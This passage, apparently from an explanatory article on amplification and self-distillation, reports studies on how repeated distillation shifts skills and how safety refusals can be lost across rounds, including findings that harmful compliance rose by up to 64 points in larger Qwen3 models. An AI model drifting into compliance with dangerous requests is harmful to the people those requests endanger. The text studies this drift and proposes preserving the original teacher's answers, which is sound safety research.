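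Repeated distillation can improve or degrade ordinary skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 21 to 66 per cent in 30 steps. *ReSAIL* (2026) reports that the task success of AI agents collapsed over successive cycles of self-distillation. The agents did worse even when given the extra information reserved for the teacher, so the teacher was deteriorating along with the student. Adding a method for retaining the teacher's earlier behaviour and training only on selected steps raised success in the last of three cycles by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

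### If students grow from round to round

A developer running amplification may well make X larger in each round, since its task gets harder. Du and colleagues don't treat this case, but the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. In that model, doubling the number of parameters lowers the cut-off frequency by a factor of about 2.1. The one-in-a-million refusal in the worked example was 11 times rarer than the cut-off, so a student would have room for it after about four doublings.

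Extra capacity isn't enough, however, because the student can learn the refusal only from a teacher that still refuses. If H and the copies of X rebuild the refusal in every round, a growing student eventually keeps it, and from then on each copy passes it to the next teacher. If they don't, the teacher complies with the dangerous request, and a larger student only copies that compliance more exactly, so the refusal stays lost as X grows. The developer can prevent this by saving the original teacher, or its answers to a set of dangerous prompts, and mixing those answers into every later round.

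Larger models aren't protected from the drift in self-distillation either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, harmful compliance rose more in larger models. The smallest model, which had complied often to begin with, became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rate rose by 64 percentage points. They attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to the cue.
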